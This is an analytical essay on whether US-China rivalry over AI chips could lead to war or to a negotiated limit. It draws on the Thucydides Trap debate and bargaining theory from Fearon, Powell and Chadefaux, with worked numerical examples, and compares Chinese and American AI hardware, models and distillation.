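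Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason the rivalry between the United States and China might not lead to war. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Mira Rapp-Hooper expects them to make both governments more cautious and to keep their competition below the level of war. Hugh White is less sure, because he worries that each government believes the other is more reluctant to fight and will back down first, much as governments believed in July 1914.

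Deterrence discourages war but not other forms of rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and restricted trade for decades. A lower risk of war does not by itself make an agreement on chips more likely.

### Did Thucydides describe a trap?

Allison's account of how fear leads to war could be right even if his count is unreliable. He takes that account from Thucydides, and scholars disagree about what Thucydides meant. The classicist Neville Morley argues in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues that Thucydides called the war "compelled" or "forced", not inevitable. Thucydides also gave weight to individuals' decisions, pressure from allies and chance.

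One grievance Thucydides described was about trade. Athens had shut merchants from Megara, an ally of Sparta, out of the harbours it controlled. Sparta said Athens could avoid war by lifting the ban, but Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, persuaded his fellow citizens to refuse. The original example of the trap therefore included a trade restriction that one side had offered to bargain over, though historians still argue about how sincere the offer was.

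Arthur Waldron's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017) goes further, arguing that the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian long ago proved that no such trap exists. McKinney's *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap* (2017) calls Waldron's review superficial. Morley also rejects this use of Kagan. If Kagan is right, Thucydides may have misjudged the causes of the Peloponnesian War, but power shifts could still be dangerous in other cases.

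Misenheimer concludes that Thucydides' text does not support inevitability and that its lessons are about leadership and political decisions. This is a limited objection to Allison because, as Foot notes, his *Destined for War* ends by stressing the free choices of Pericles and the Athenians and says that different choices would have had different results. But the shift in power explains less if the outcome depends more on such choices.

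### Other explanations of when powers fight

The political scientist Steve Chan rejects single-cause explanations. In his reply to the reviewers of his book *Thucydides's Trap?*, published in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, he argues that war can have several causes, and that a power shift may be only one of them. In the book he suggests that envy, anger and desperation help turn power shifts into wars. He doubts that the ruling power always defends the status quo, and considers the United States more revisionist than China. Tadeusz Kugler, another contributor to the roundtable, objects that China has built the world's second-largest navy, opened bases abroad and seized territory in the South China Sea.

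Chan also worries that the theory could help bring about what it predicts. Leaders who expect war will arm for it and read the other side's moves as preparations. Yuan-kang Wang replies that a historical warning can also spur people to prevent a disaster. Hanania offers some support for Chan. He finds that nearly all the prominent analysts who adopted Allison's framing then recommended more confrontation, although Allison presents accommodation as an option.

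Most of the 16 cases are European. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang look instead at about 1,500 years of East Asian history. They find that before the twentieth century almost every regime change there began with an internal challenge, and that the region was often stable because states agreed on their relative rank. They conclude that domestic trouble has been a greater danger to East Asian powers than a rival catching up.

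This is a good reason not to treat European history as a universal pattern, but it is little evidence of what happens at parity, because China was far stronger than its neighbours for much of the period. Organski's theory also predicts peace when one state is far ahead. Not everyone accepts that the period was so peaceful. Wang's research on the Song and Ming dynasties, which Chan cites, finds that Chinese rulers practised power politics and pursued expansion.

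In "The Peril of Peaking Powers" (2023), Michael Beckley argues that great powers often became more aggressive when rapid growth gave way to a long slowdown. In his account, leaders feared that their opportunities were disappearing, and businesses wanted secure markets and resources abroad. In *Danger Zone* (2022), he and Hal Brands apply similar reasoning to Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, whereas Allison's case file treats both as rising powers.

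If Beckley is right, China could become more dangerous when it stops gaining on the United States. Chip controls might then calm American fears by slowing China's rise, but also convince Chinese leaders that they had to act soon, a risk that Allison's thesis does not bring out. China's output has already fallen relative to America's since 2020 at market exchange rates. But a peak is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time, and a slowdown can also leave a government with less money for aggression abroad.

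### What base rate applies to chips?

All the percentages in the table measure how often rivalries led to wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year, not the chance that talks about chips will succeed or fail. Only 4 of the 16 rivalries stayed peaceful, but that doesn't mean a deal on chips has a one-in-four chance.

Peace and agreement do not reliably go together in Allison's cases. Britain kept the peace with the United States through mostly one-sided concessions, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 despite their 1939 non-aggression pact. The list Allison's team compiled covers rivalries, so it can't provide a base rate for chip agreements. That would require a list of rivals' attempts to limit or trade strategic goods, including the attempts that failed.

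Even for war, the recent record is only a rough guide. One war in seven cases suggests that the risk is now well below Allison's 75 percent, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 60 percent.

Crowe's argument about capabilities is easier to apply to chips than any of these figures. Allison recounts in his 2015 article that in 1910 Theodore Roosevelt asked Kaiser Wilhelm II whether he would consider a pause in Germany's naval race with Britain. Wilhelm refused, but assured Roosevelt that a war between the two countries was unthinkable. The assurance was worth little by Crowe's reasoning, because Germany would still have the ships if Wilhelm or his successor changed his mind. A limit on the ships would have been worth more to Britain, provided that Germany kept to it as it grew stronger.

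## Why would a shift in power make an agreement hard to keep?

A state that is growing stronger has trouble making credible promises, even when it is sincere. It can offer to restrain itself in ten years, but by then it will have more power and more to gain from breaking its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

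The idea helps explain why governments fight instead of settling. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both do better by settling on roughly those terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that scholars who blamed war on anarchy or on shifting power had not explained what prevents such a settlement. The two explanations he found convincing were that governments may misjudge each other, because each has reason to bluff about its strength and resolve, and that they may face a commitment problem.

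Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with the German and Austrian fear of Russia's growth before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks nobody would have believed it, because a stronger Russia could have pressed for more and Austria would have had to give way. A declining state may therefore fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon doesn't claim that this alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

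### A worked example

Suppose two powers divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The established power would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second, and p2 is lower because the rival is growing. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses c once from fighting.

If the established power attacks now, it can expect 2·p1 − c. If it waits, the rising power can give it at most the whole prize now, worth 1. Later it can hope for no more than p2 + c, because the rising power could get 1 − p2 − c by fighting and would refuse to take less. So it attacks now if

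2·p1 − c > 1 + p2 + c.

Suppose p1 is 0.8 and c is 0.05. An immediate war is then worth 1.55 to the established power. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.3, the best peace it can get is worth 1.35, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.6, the best peace is worth 1.65, so the two powers can make a deal.

In the case that ends in war, both sides would have preferred a settlement in which the established power took everything now and 0.6 later. The established power would get 1.60 instead of the 1.55 it can expect from war, and the rising power would get 0.40 instead of 0.35. But once the rising power has grown, it can get 0.65 by fighting, so it has no reason to accept 0.40. War happens in this case even though neither government has misunderstood the other or is unusually greedy.

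The condition for war can also be written as

p1 − p2 > (1 − p1) + 2c.

The left side is the fall in the established power's chances of winning. On the right, 1 − p1 is the most the rising power can hand over now beyond what its rival could expect to win in a war, and 2c is what the two save by not fighting. With these numbers, any fall of more than 0.3 leads to war.

### Why large, fast shifts are the dangerous ones

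Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. He found the same condition in preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

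The speed of the shift matters because a rising power can compensate its rival only while the rival is still strong, and a slow shift gives it more time to do so. If the example has a third period, a war now is worth 3 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 2.35 to the established power. If its chance of winning drops to 0.6 after the first period and stays there, the best peace is worth 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 2.25, so it attacks. If its chance instead drops to 0.7 after the first period and to 0.6 after the second, the best peace is worth 2.45 and there is no war.

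A fall to 0.6 was harmless with two periods but leads to war with three, because the established power would be weak for longer. Powell also considers the case with no final period, in which governments care about the future almost as much as the present. If a war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, the established power attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d / (1 − d). If a war would destroy 5 percent, this threshold is just over 5 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough to justify attacking. A nuclear war would surely destroy that much, which is a strong reason to doubt that either Washington or Beijing would start a major war merely to stop the other's growth.

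Economic growth, even China's, is usually too slow to cause the abrupt shifts in these examples. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments, such as nuclear programmes (discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). If a rival can see such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. War becomes likely when a state might be investing in secret, and the rival may then attack a country that is building nothing. By this reasoning, the gradual overtaking that worried Organski is less dangerous than a hidden project that could change the balance of power within a year or two.

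### Chips as something that changes future power

In the example, p2 was fixed in advance. AI chips could help determine it, to the extent that computing power turns into military or economic power, so a limit on chips is a bargain over p2 itself.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this kind of bargain using territory, since gaining land improves a state's odds in a later war. Fearon proved that the two sides never fight as long as those odds change smoothly with the land each holds, even though one small concession leads to more. One side gains ground through a series of demands that are each too small to fight over, a practice known as salami tactics. The demands stop at a stable division if extra land adds little to military strength, but the weaker state can lose nearly everything if the land adds a lot.

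War can return when a state's odds of winning jump, for instance because holding one mountain pass makes invasion far easier. Powell found that the jump has to be fairly large to cause war if fighting would destroy part of what the states want.

Selling AI chips to China resembles the smooth case if each extra thousand chips adds a little to Chinese power. Washington could then license small batches and stop when it liked, but it might concede a great deal without ever facing a clear decision. If a certain amount of compute would suddenly yield a decisive weapon, the chips are more like the mountain pass. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous chip sales are is over which of these descriptions is right.

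Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength to avoid an attack. In his basic model, states never go to war if they can freely negotiate over the resources that determine their power, however large the expected shift.

In the earlier example, if the rising power accepts a cap on chips that holds p2 at 0.6 instead of letting it fall to 0.3, and both sides trust the cap, the established power takes 0.90 of the prize now and 0.65 later. Its total is 1.55, the same as it could expect from war. The rising power gets 0.10 now and 0.35 later, a total of 0.45, compared with 0.35 from war. If the established power's first share were 0.95, each side would be 0.05 better off than if they fought.

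The rising power would do better with neither a cap nor a war, since it could then demand at least 0.65 in the second period alone. It accepts the cap only because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Beijing has good reason not to expect an American attack. If it doesn't expect one, Washington would have to offer something else in exchange for a cap or threaten something short of war.

States have sometimes restrained themselves for the reason Chadefaux gives. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Other states have compensated a worried rival instead. Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, and the partition of Poland restored the balance by giving Austria land. The loss fell on Poland, and much of the cost of an American-Chinese deal on chips could likewise fall on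 Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies.

Chadefaux also explains why such bargains can fail. A state cannot hand over knowledge or experience as it can hand over ships. He argues that this matters less than it seems, because knowledge needs material resources to work with and a state can always adjust those. As an illustration he writes power as

p = M^a × I^(1−a),

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones, and a for the weight of the material ones. The same formula suggests how awkward the adjustment could be for AI. If hardware and know-how count equally, and Chinese researchers double the value of their know-how, China would have to halve its stock of chips to stay at the same level of power. A cap that simply fixed the number of chips would not keep p2 fixed for long.

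The other difficulty is that some sources of power are also worth having for their own sake. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might be unwilling to reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. This is truer of AI chips than of warships, because hospitals, factories and software companies all want chips. A country therefore gives up more in peacetime by capping chips than by capping warships. A rising state that cares less about the future than its rival does may also refuse to give up much today, even when refusing leads to war.

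### What would make a cap trusted?

The cap in the example would work even if the established power did not trust it completely. Let q be the probability the established power assigns to its rival secretly breaking the cap and pushing p2 down to 0.3. The established power must then receive at least 0.90 + 0.30q in the first period to prefer the cap to war. A one-in-ten risk of cheating raises this minimum to 0.93. At a one-in-three risk, the established power needs the entire prize, and at any higher risk it would prefer war even if offered all of it.

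Distrust therefore hurts the rising power, which has to make larger concessions to offset it. China would have its own reasons to want good verification, although inspectors might learn secrets it wanted to keep.

Detecting a violation is of little use unless the other side can respond in time. Advanced chip factories take a long time to build, so a rival that noticed new construction might have years to react. A secret stockpile of finished chips would give far less warning.

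In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over the terms, then face a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each could gain by cheating once but would lose if the other retaliated. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time are less tempted to cheat, but they also bargain harder because they will have to live with the terms for longer. A lasting limit on chips might therefore be easier to enforce than a brief one but harder to agree on.

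Chips could also be the reward for compliance. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggests this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Countries that met agreed safety and security standards would get access to the next generation of chips, and a country that broke the rules could lose its supply or even have its existing chips switched off remotely.

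China might well refuse such an arrangement, because the established power has a commitment problem too. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. If China closed its own chip projects in exchange for American supplies, Washington could later demand further concessions, and China would need years to restart the projects. An exchange that left Chinese factories running would be easier for Beijing to accept, but would do less to keep p2 fixed.

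### Why economic denial is more tempting than war

Preventive action includes economic measures as well as force, and economic measures do far less harm to the country that uses them. In the two-period example, once war would inflict losses of more than 0.3 on each of the two powers, the established power would not attack even if it expected to lose all its strength in the next period. A conflict between nuclear powers could easily cause greater losses than that. With export controls, the United States loses some sales and some goodwill among its allies, and faces whatever China does in return.

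A measure with so small a downside can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose an export control lowers the established power's payoff by 0.01 and has a one-in-four chance of raising p2 from 0.3 to 0.4. The expected gain is 0.025, more than the loss, so the established power imposes it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues that a tiny chance of success does little to discourage an attack on an AI project if the attack requires little investment. An established power that fears a rival's growth may therefore impose export controls long before it goes to war.

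Sabotage lies somewhere between the two. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. A cyberattack on a data centre would cost far less than an invasion, but it could lead to one, so the attacker's eventual losses are hard to judge in advance.

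A government that loses little from its export controls has little reason to trade them away, which makes a negotiated limit harder to reach. A deal can share out only the losses it avoids, but these include the target's losses, and a target that suffers badly may be willing to make concessions for relief. The target can also retaliate until the controls harm both sides, as China did with rare earths in 2025.

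Denial doesn't settle the dispute as a war does in the model, because the target survives and a chokepoint weakens with use. A government that expects this should want to trade its leverage for concessions while that leverage is still worth something. But a target that expects it has reason to wait, and the two may never agree on terms.

### Do states refuse deals that help a rival more?

A government may reject a deal that would make it richer because the deal would make its rival richer still. Joseph Grieco defended this view in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), against scholars who thought that states mainly needed institutions to stop cheating. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

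U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap.

Suppose a deal on chip sales is worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China. If Washington does not mind the gap, k is 0, its satisfaction is 2 and it accepts. If k is 1, its satisfaction is 2 − 4 = −2 and it refuses. China could still get Washington to accept by giving it 2 in some other form, such as cheaper minerals, which would leave each side with 4. Grieco's argument implies that unequal deals are harder to reach, but that side payments can help.

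Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worries about a rival gaining more prevent cooperation only in special circumstances. They matter most when there are just two states, because one state's relative gain is its only competitor's loss. With more states, a government that turns down good deals falls behind those that accept them. The United States and China are closer to the two-state case than most pairs of countries, since no third country has comparable AI companies. But American chip firms that refuse to sell may still lose customers to other suppliers.

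In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell models governments that care only about their own gains. They still refuse to cooperate if a partner that pulls ahead could benefit from using its advantage to fight them. When war would do too much damage for that to be worthwhile, they cooperate again. Fearon cites this model for the related point that the prospect of future dealings cannot sustain cooperation if a single betrayal might destroy one of the parties.

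Powell's version is more useful for chips because it ties the worry about relative gains to what a rival could do with the goods. Under it, Washington has little reason to care who profits more from trade in phone chips, and much more reason to care about chips that could improve weapons or cyberattacks. It also links the debate over relative gains to the commitment problem, since an unequal gain today matters if it changes the terms each side can demand later.

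Nuclear weapons limit what either country could do with an advantage in AI. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that nuclear-armed North Korea is quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, won by the side willing to run the greater risk, and older wars to wrestling matches. He doubts that AI could ever guarantee a disarming first strike or a perfect defence, partly because nobody could test either. He therefore sees little reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from developing advanced AI first.

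Fearon does allow that AI could help a country take territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on American forces around Taiwan. Relative gains from chips may therefore matter most in a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of preventive war to AI. They assume rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and examine its political effects. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They consider three ways in which fear of a shift in power might lead to war, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

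They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This reverses the usual expectation that the state that is behind will attack the leader. If they are right, a state that is behind has particular reason to want an agreement before anyone reaches AGI, because the danger to it grows afterwards. The leader might see less need for an agreement, even though it would be the state most tempted to attack.

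These judgements come from reasoning about scenarios, with no past cases to check them against. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's 1995 article and reaches the gloomier conclusion that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The answer depends heavily on how decisive one expects the technology to be. In the worked example, a fall to 0.6 leads to peace and a fall to 0.3 leads to war, and nobody can say with confidence which is closer to the effect AI would have.

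Leaders will act on what they believe about the shift in power, right or wrong. Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. The newsletter Import AI infers from RAND's work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, though keeping them ignorant is hardly a sensible alternative.

The speed of the shift also matters, for the reason Powell gives. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. That would be a fairly slow shift, with time for bargaining. In the same collection, Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave much less time to bargain.

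A state can lower the risk by making an attack less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course the technology takes. Mueller's earlier chapter describes another option, reassurance, which includes transparency and agreements to share technology.

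China may not want to attack in any case. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, believing that it would be better at using the technology. It would then gain more from stealing American research than from destroying American data centres.

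## How close is China to parity in AI hardware, and does hardware decide the matter?

How much a chip limit would cost each side depends on where the two stand and which of them is gaining. In AI hardware the United States is far ahead and probably still pulling away. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself. China therefore has about

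10 / 72 = 14 percent

of American capacity, while parity conventionally begins at 80 percent. In national output at market exchange rates, China has already reached 66 percent.

Some Chinese computing is hard to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10 percent figure left out all of these chips, adding them would raise China's capacity to only about a fifth of America's. China's total also excludes the chips its companies rent abroad, whether one counts by location or by owner.

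The gap in installed compute is probably widening. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 72 percent of them go to the United States, China has to add about 2.3 million to stay at 14 percent of American capacity. Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, will produce about 880,000. Smaller Chinese firms, imports and smuggling would have to supply the other 1.4 million, and American purchases of Google's and Amazon's chips increase the number China needs. However, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the electrical power it uses, assumes that China's share of the world total will rise from about 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031.

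### Why Huawei trails Nvidia

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has a peak speed of 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations a second) in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models often use. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops. Epoch AI expects this gap to grow from about 7-fold to about 17.5-fold in 2027. But if an Ascend costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia's chip does only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips may offer equal memory speed per dollar.

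Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips it makes, but it remains far behind in computing power. It made 800,000 chips in 2025, or 18 percent of the number Nvidia sold, and should make 1.5 million in 2026, or 25 percent. Because Huawei's chips are slower, those 1.5 million would provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

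One cause is fabrication. Because SMIC lacks EUV machines, its best process fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips use. Both foundries are improving, but the ratio should stay close to two to one until 2030.

Memory is the tighter constraint for now. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before American controls took effect, and will probably run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Half use slower, more ordinary memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

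Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors, the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks quickly as Chinese factories expand, while the gap in chip performance more than triples. As a result, the output that Huawei can sustain without foreign memory doubles relative to Nvidia's, from about half a percent to 1 percent. Huawei's total output could fall from nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's to around 1 percent, because the foreign memory runs out. A writer could therefore use the same estimates to argue that China is gaining or losing ground, depending on which trend they quote.

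Epoch AI forecasts that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia might produce in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic to get around the limits of SMIC's process, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. The forecasts rely on supply estimates, and the figures for smuggled memory are guesses based partly on two distributors' revenues. However, the gap is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

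Huawei does better at connecting chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips on one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, although chips that are far apart in such a large system communicate more slowly. Huawei's individual sites are still small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. It is one of the largest AI sites in China but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

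China is much closer to parity in data centres and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. It also tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, about twice as many as Stanford HAI's comparison of the two countries allows for, so counts of facilities are not very reliable. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China is expanding its power supply rapidly, which could help it narrow the gap. For now, China has too few good chips to take full advantage of that power.

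| Measure | United States and partners | China | China's share of the US figure | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | 14% | Probably widening |
| AI chips made in 2026 (Nvidia, Huawei) | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 25% | Closing |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 4% | Probably widening to 2028 |
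| Peak speed of best chip, in petaflops | 13.5 | 2 | 15% | Widening |
| Transistors per square millimetre (TSMC, SMIC) | 224 million | 113 million | 50% | Stable |
| Usable HBM (Nvidia's supply, Huawei's Chinese supply) | 73 units | 1 unit | 1% | Closing |
| All data-centre capacity | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 43% | Unclear |

### The gap between models is much smaller

According to Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese.

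Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, then released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, reports that it ranked third on an independent index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months. All these figures fall within the range seen since 2023, so the gap between Chinese and US models looks roughly stable.

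A gap in months is hard to compare with a gap in chips, but growth rates allow a rough conversion. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a 7.2-fold American lead is worth

ln 7.2 / ln 3.3 = 1.65 years,

or about 20 months. Chinese models are therefore about a year closer to the frontier than hardware alone would suggest. This assumes that a country's best model depends on its total compute, which is only partly true, because one training run uses a small part of it. The rest of the explanation lies in good engineering, rented chips and distillation.

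### What have the controls slowed, and what have they spurred?

American controls have clearly slowed Chinese chipmaking by denying SMIC the best lithography machines and Huawei the best memory. They have also slowed some model developers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

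Evasion has delayed part of the export controls' effect. Huawei breached the controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, and its share of the stockpile of high-bandwidth memory kept production going for two more years. The controls on memory will therefore affect Huawei more in 2027 than when they began.

The controls have also given Chinese suppliers a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a forecast that Huawei's revenue from AI chips will rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, may devote 20 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. As more developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, they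 find software faults that its engineers can fix, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls, and would surely have kept working on it without them. The protected market also hasn't made Huawei a rival to Nvidia abroad. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off foreign sales because it cannot make enough chips for Chinese customers. On balance, the controls have given the United States several years in hardware but also a more determined competitor, and whether that leaves it better off depends on what happens after 2030.

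### Rented chips and distillation

Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips partly by renting them abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether. An American rule in force since 19 November restricts such rentals. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026).

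Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them with a second model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Developers can thus reuse the answer to a single expensive query many times when training a Chinese model. But distillation cannot pass on all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

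Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Reuters report included no numerical estimate from anyone, and each side had an obvious interest in the answer it gave.

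The delays at the two companies also provide some evidence. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources attributed this partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation, which suggests that distillation matters. But if it were nearly the whole explanation, Moonshot would have little reason to fear losing its rented chips. Distillation is also much more useful for staying close behind a leader than for overtaking it.

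A negotiated limit on chips would not restrict distillation unless the two governments dealt with it separately. If they did not, the United States might cap its own hardware while Chinese developers continued to learn from American models.

### Does the leading sector decide who leads?

All these comparisons assume that the country with the best chips and models will gain the most power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that what matters most is how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has so many applications that it changes most of the economy.

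The rival view is that a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries, or leading sectors. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the more advanced chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. The gains from spreading a technology may take decades to arrive. To spread one, he argues, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular businesses, and schools that train them.

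He tests the two views against Japan in the 1980s. Japanese firms were ahead in consumer electronics and other leading sectors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, whereas China does not. Ding replies that he is explaining productivity, and that Japan's challenge was real because its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.

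These two figures are inconsistent. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so output per person at 85 percent of the American level would give Japan about 43 percent of America's total output, not 71 percent. The figures must use different currency conversions, and the strong yen of the time probably raised the 71 percent figure a lot. Kang's objection is therefore serious for anyone who uses Japan's case to predict which country will have the larger economy. Japan is better evidence for Ding's narrower claim about productivity.

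Daniel Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many kinds of patent mention a technology. Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics, and he argues that few politicians will plan for gains that arrive decades later. Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, which is a fair question to ask about any government's claims for its own AI programme.

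Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign technology can hold back the spread of that technology at home. A country needs chips to run AI in its factories and offices as well as to train new models, so a shortage could slow the spread of AI in China even if Ding is right. Distillation, which Washington sees as copying, partly offsets the shortage. Reuters found that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing.

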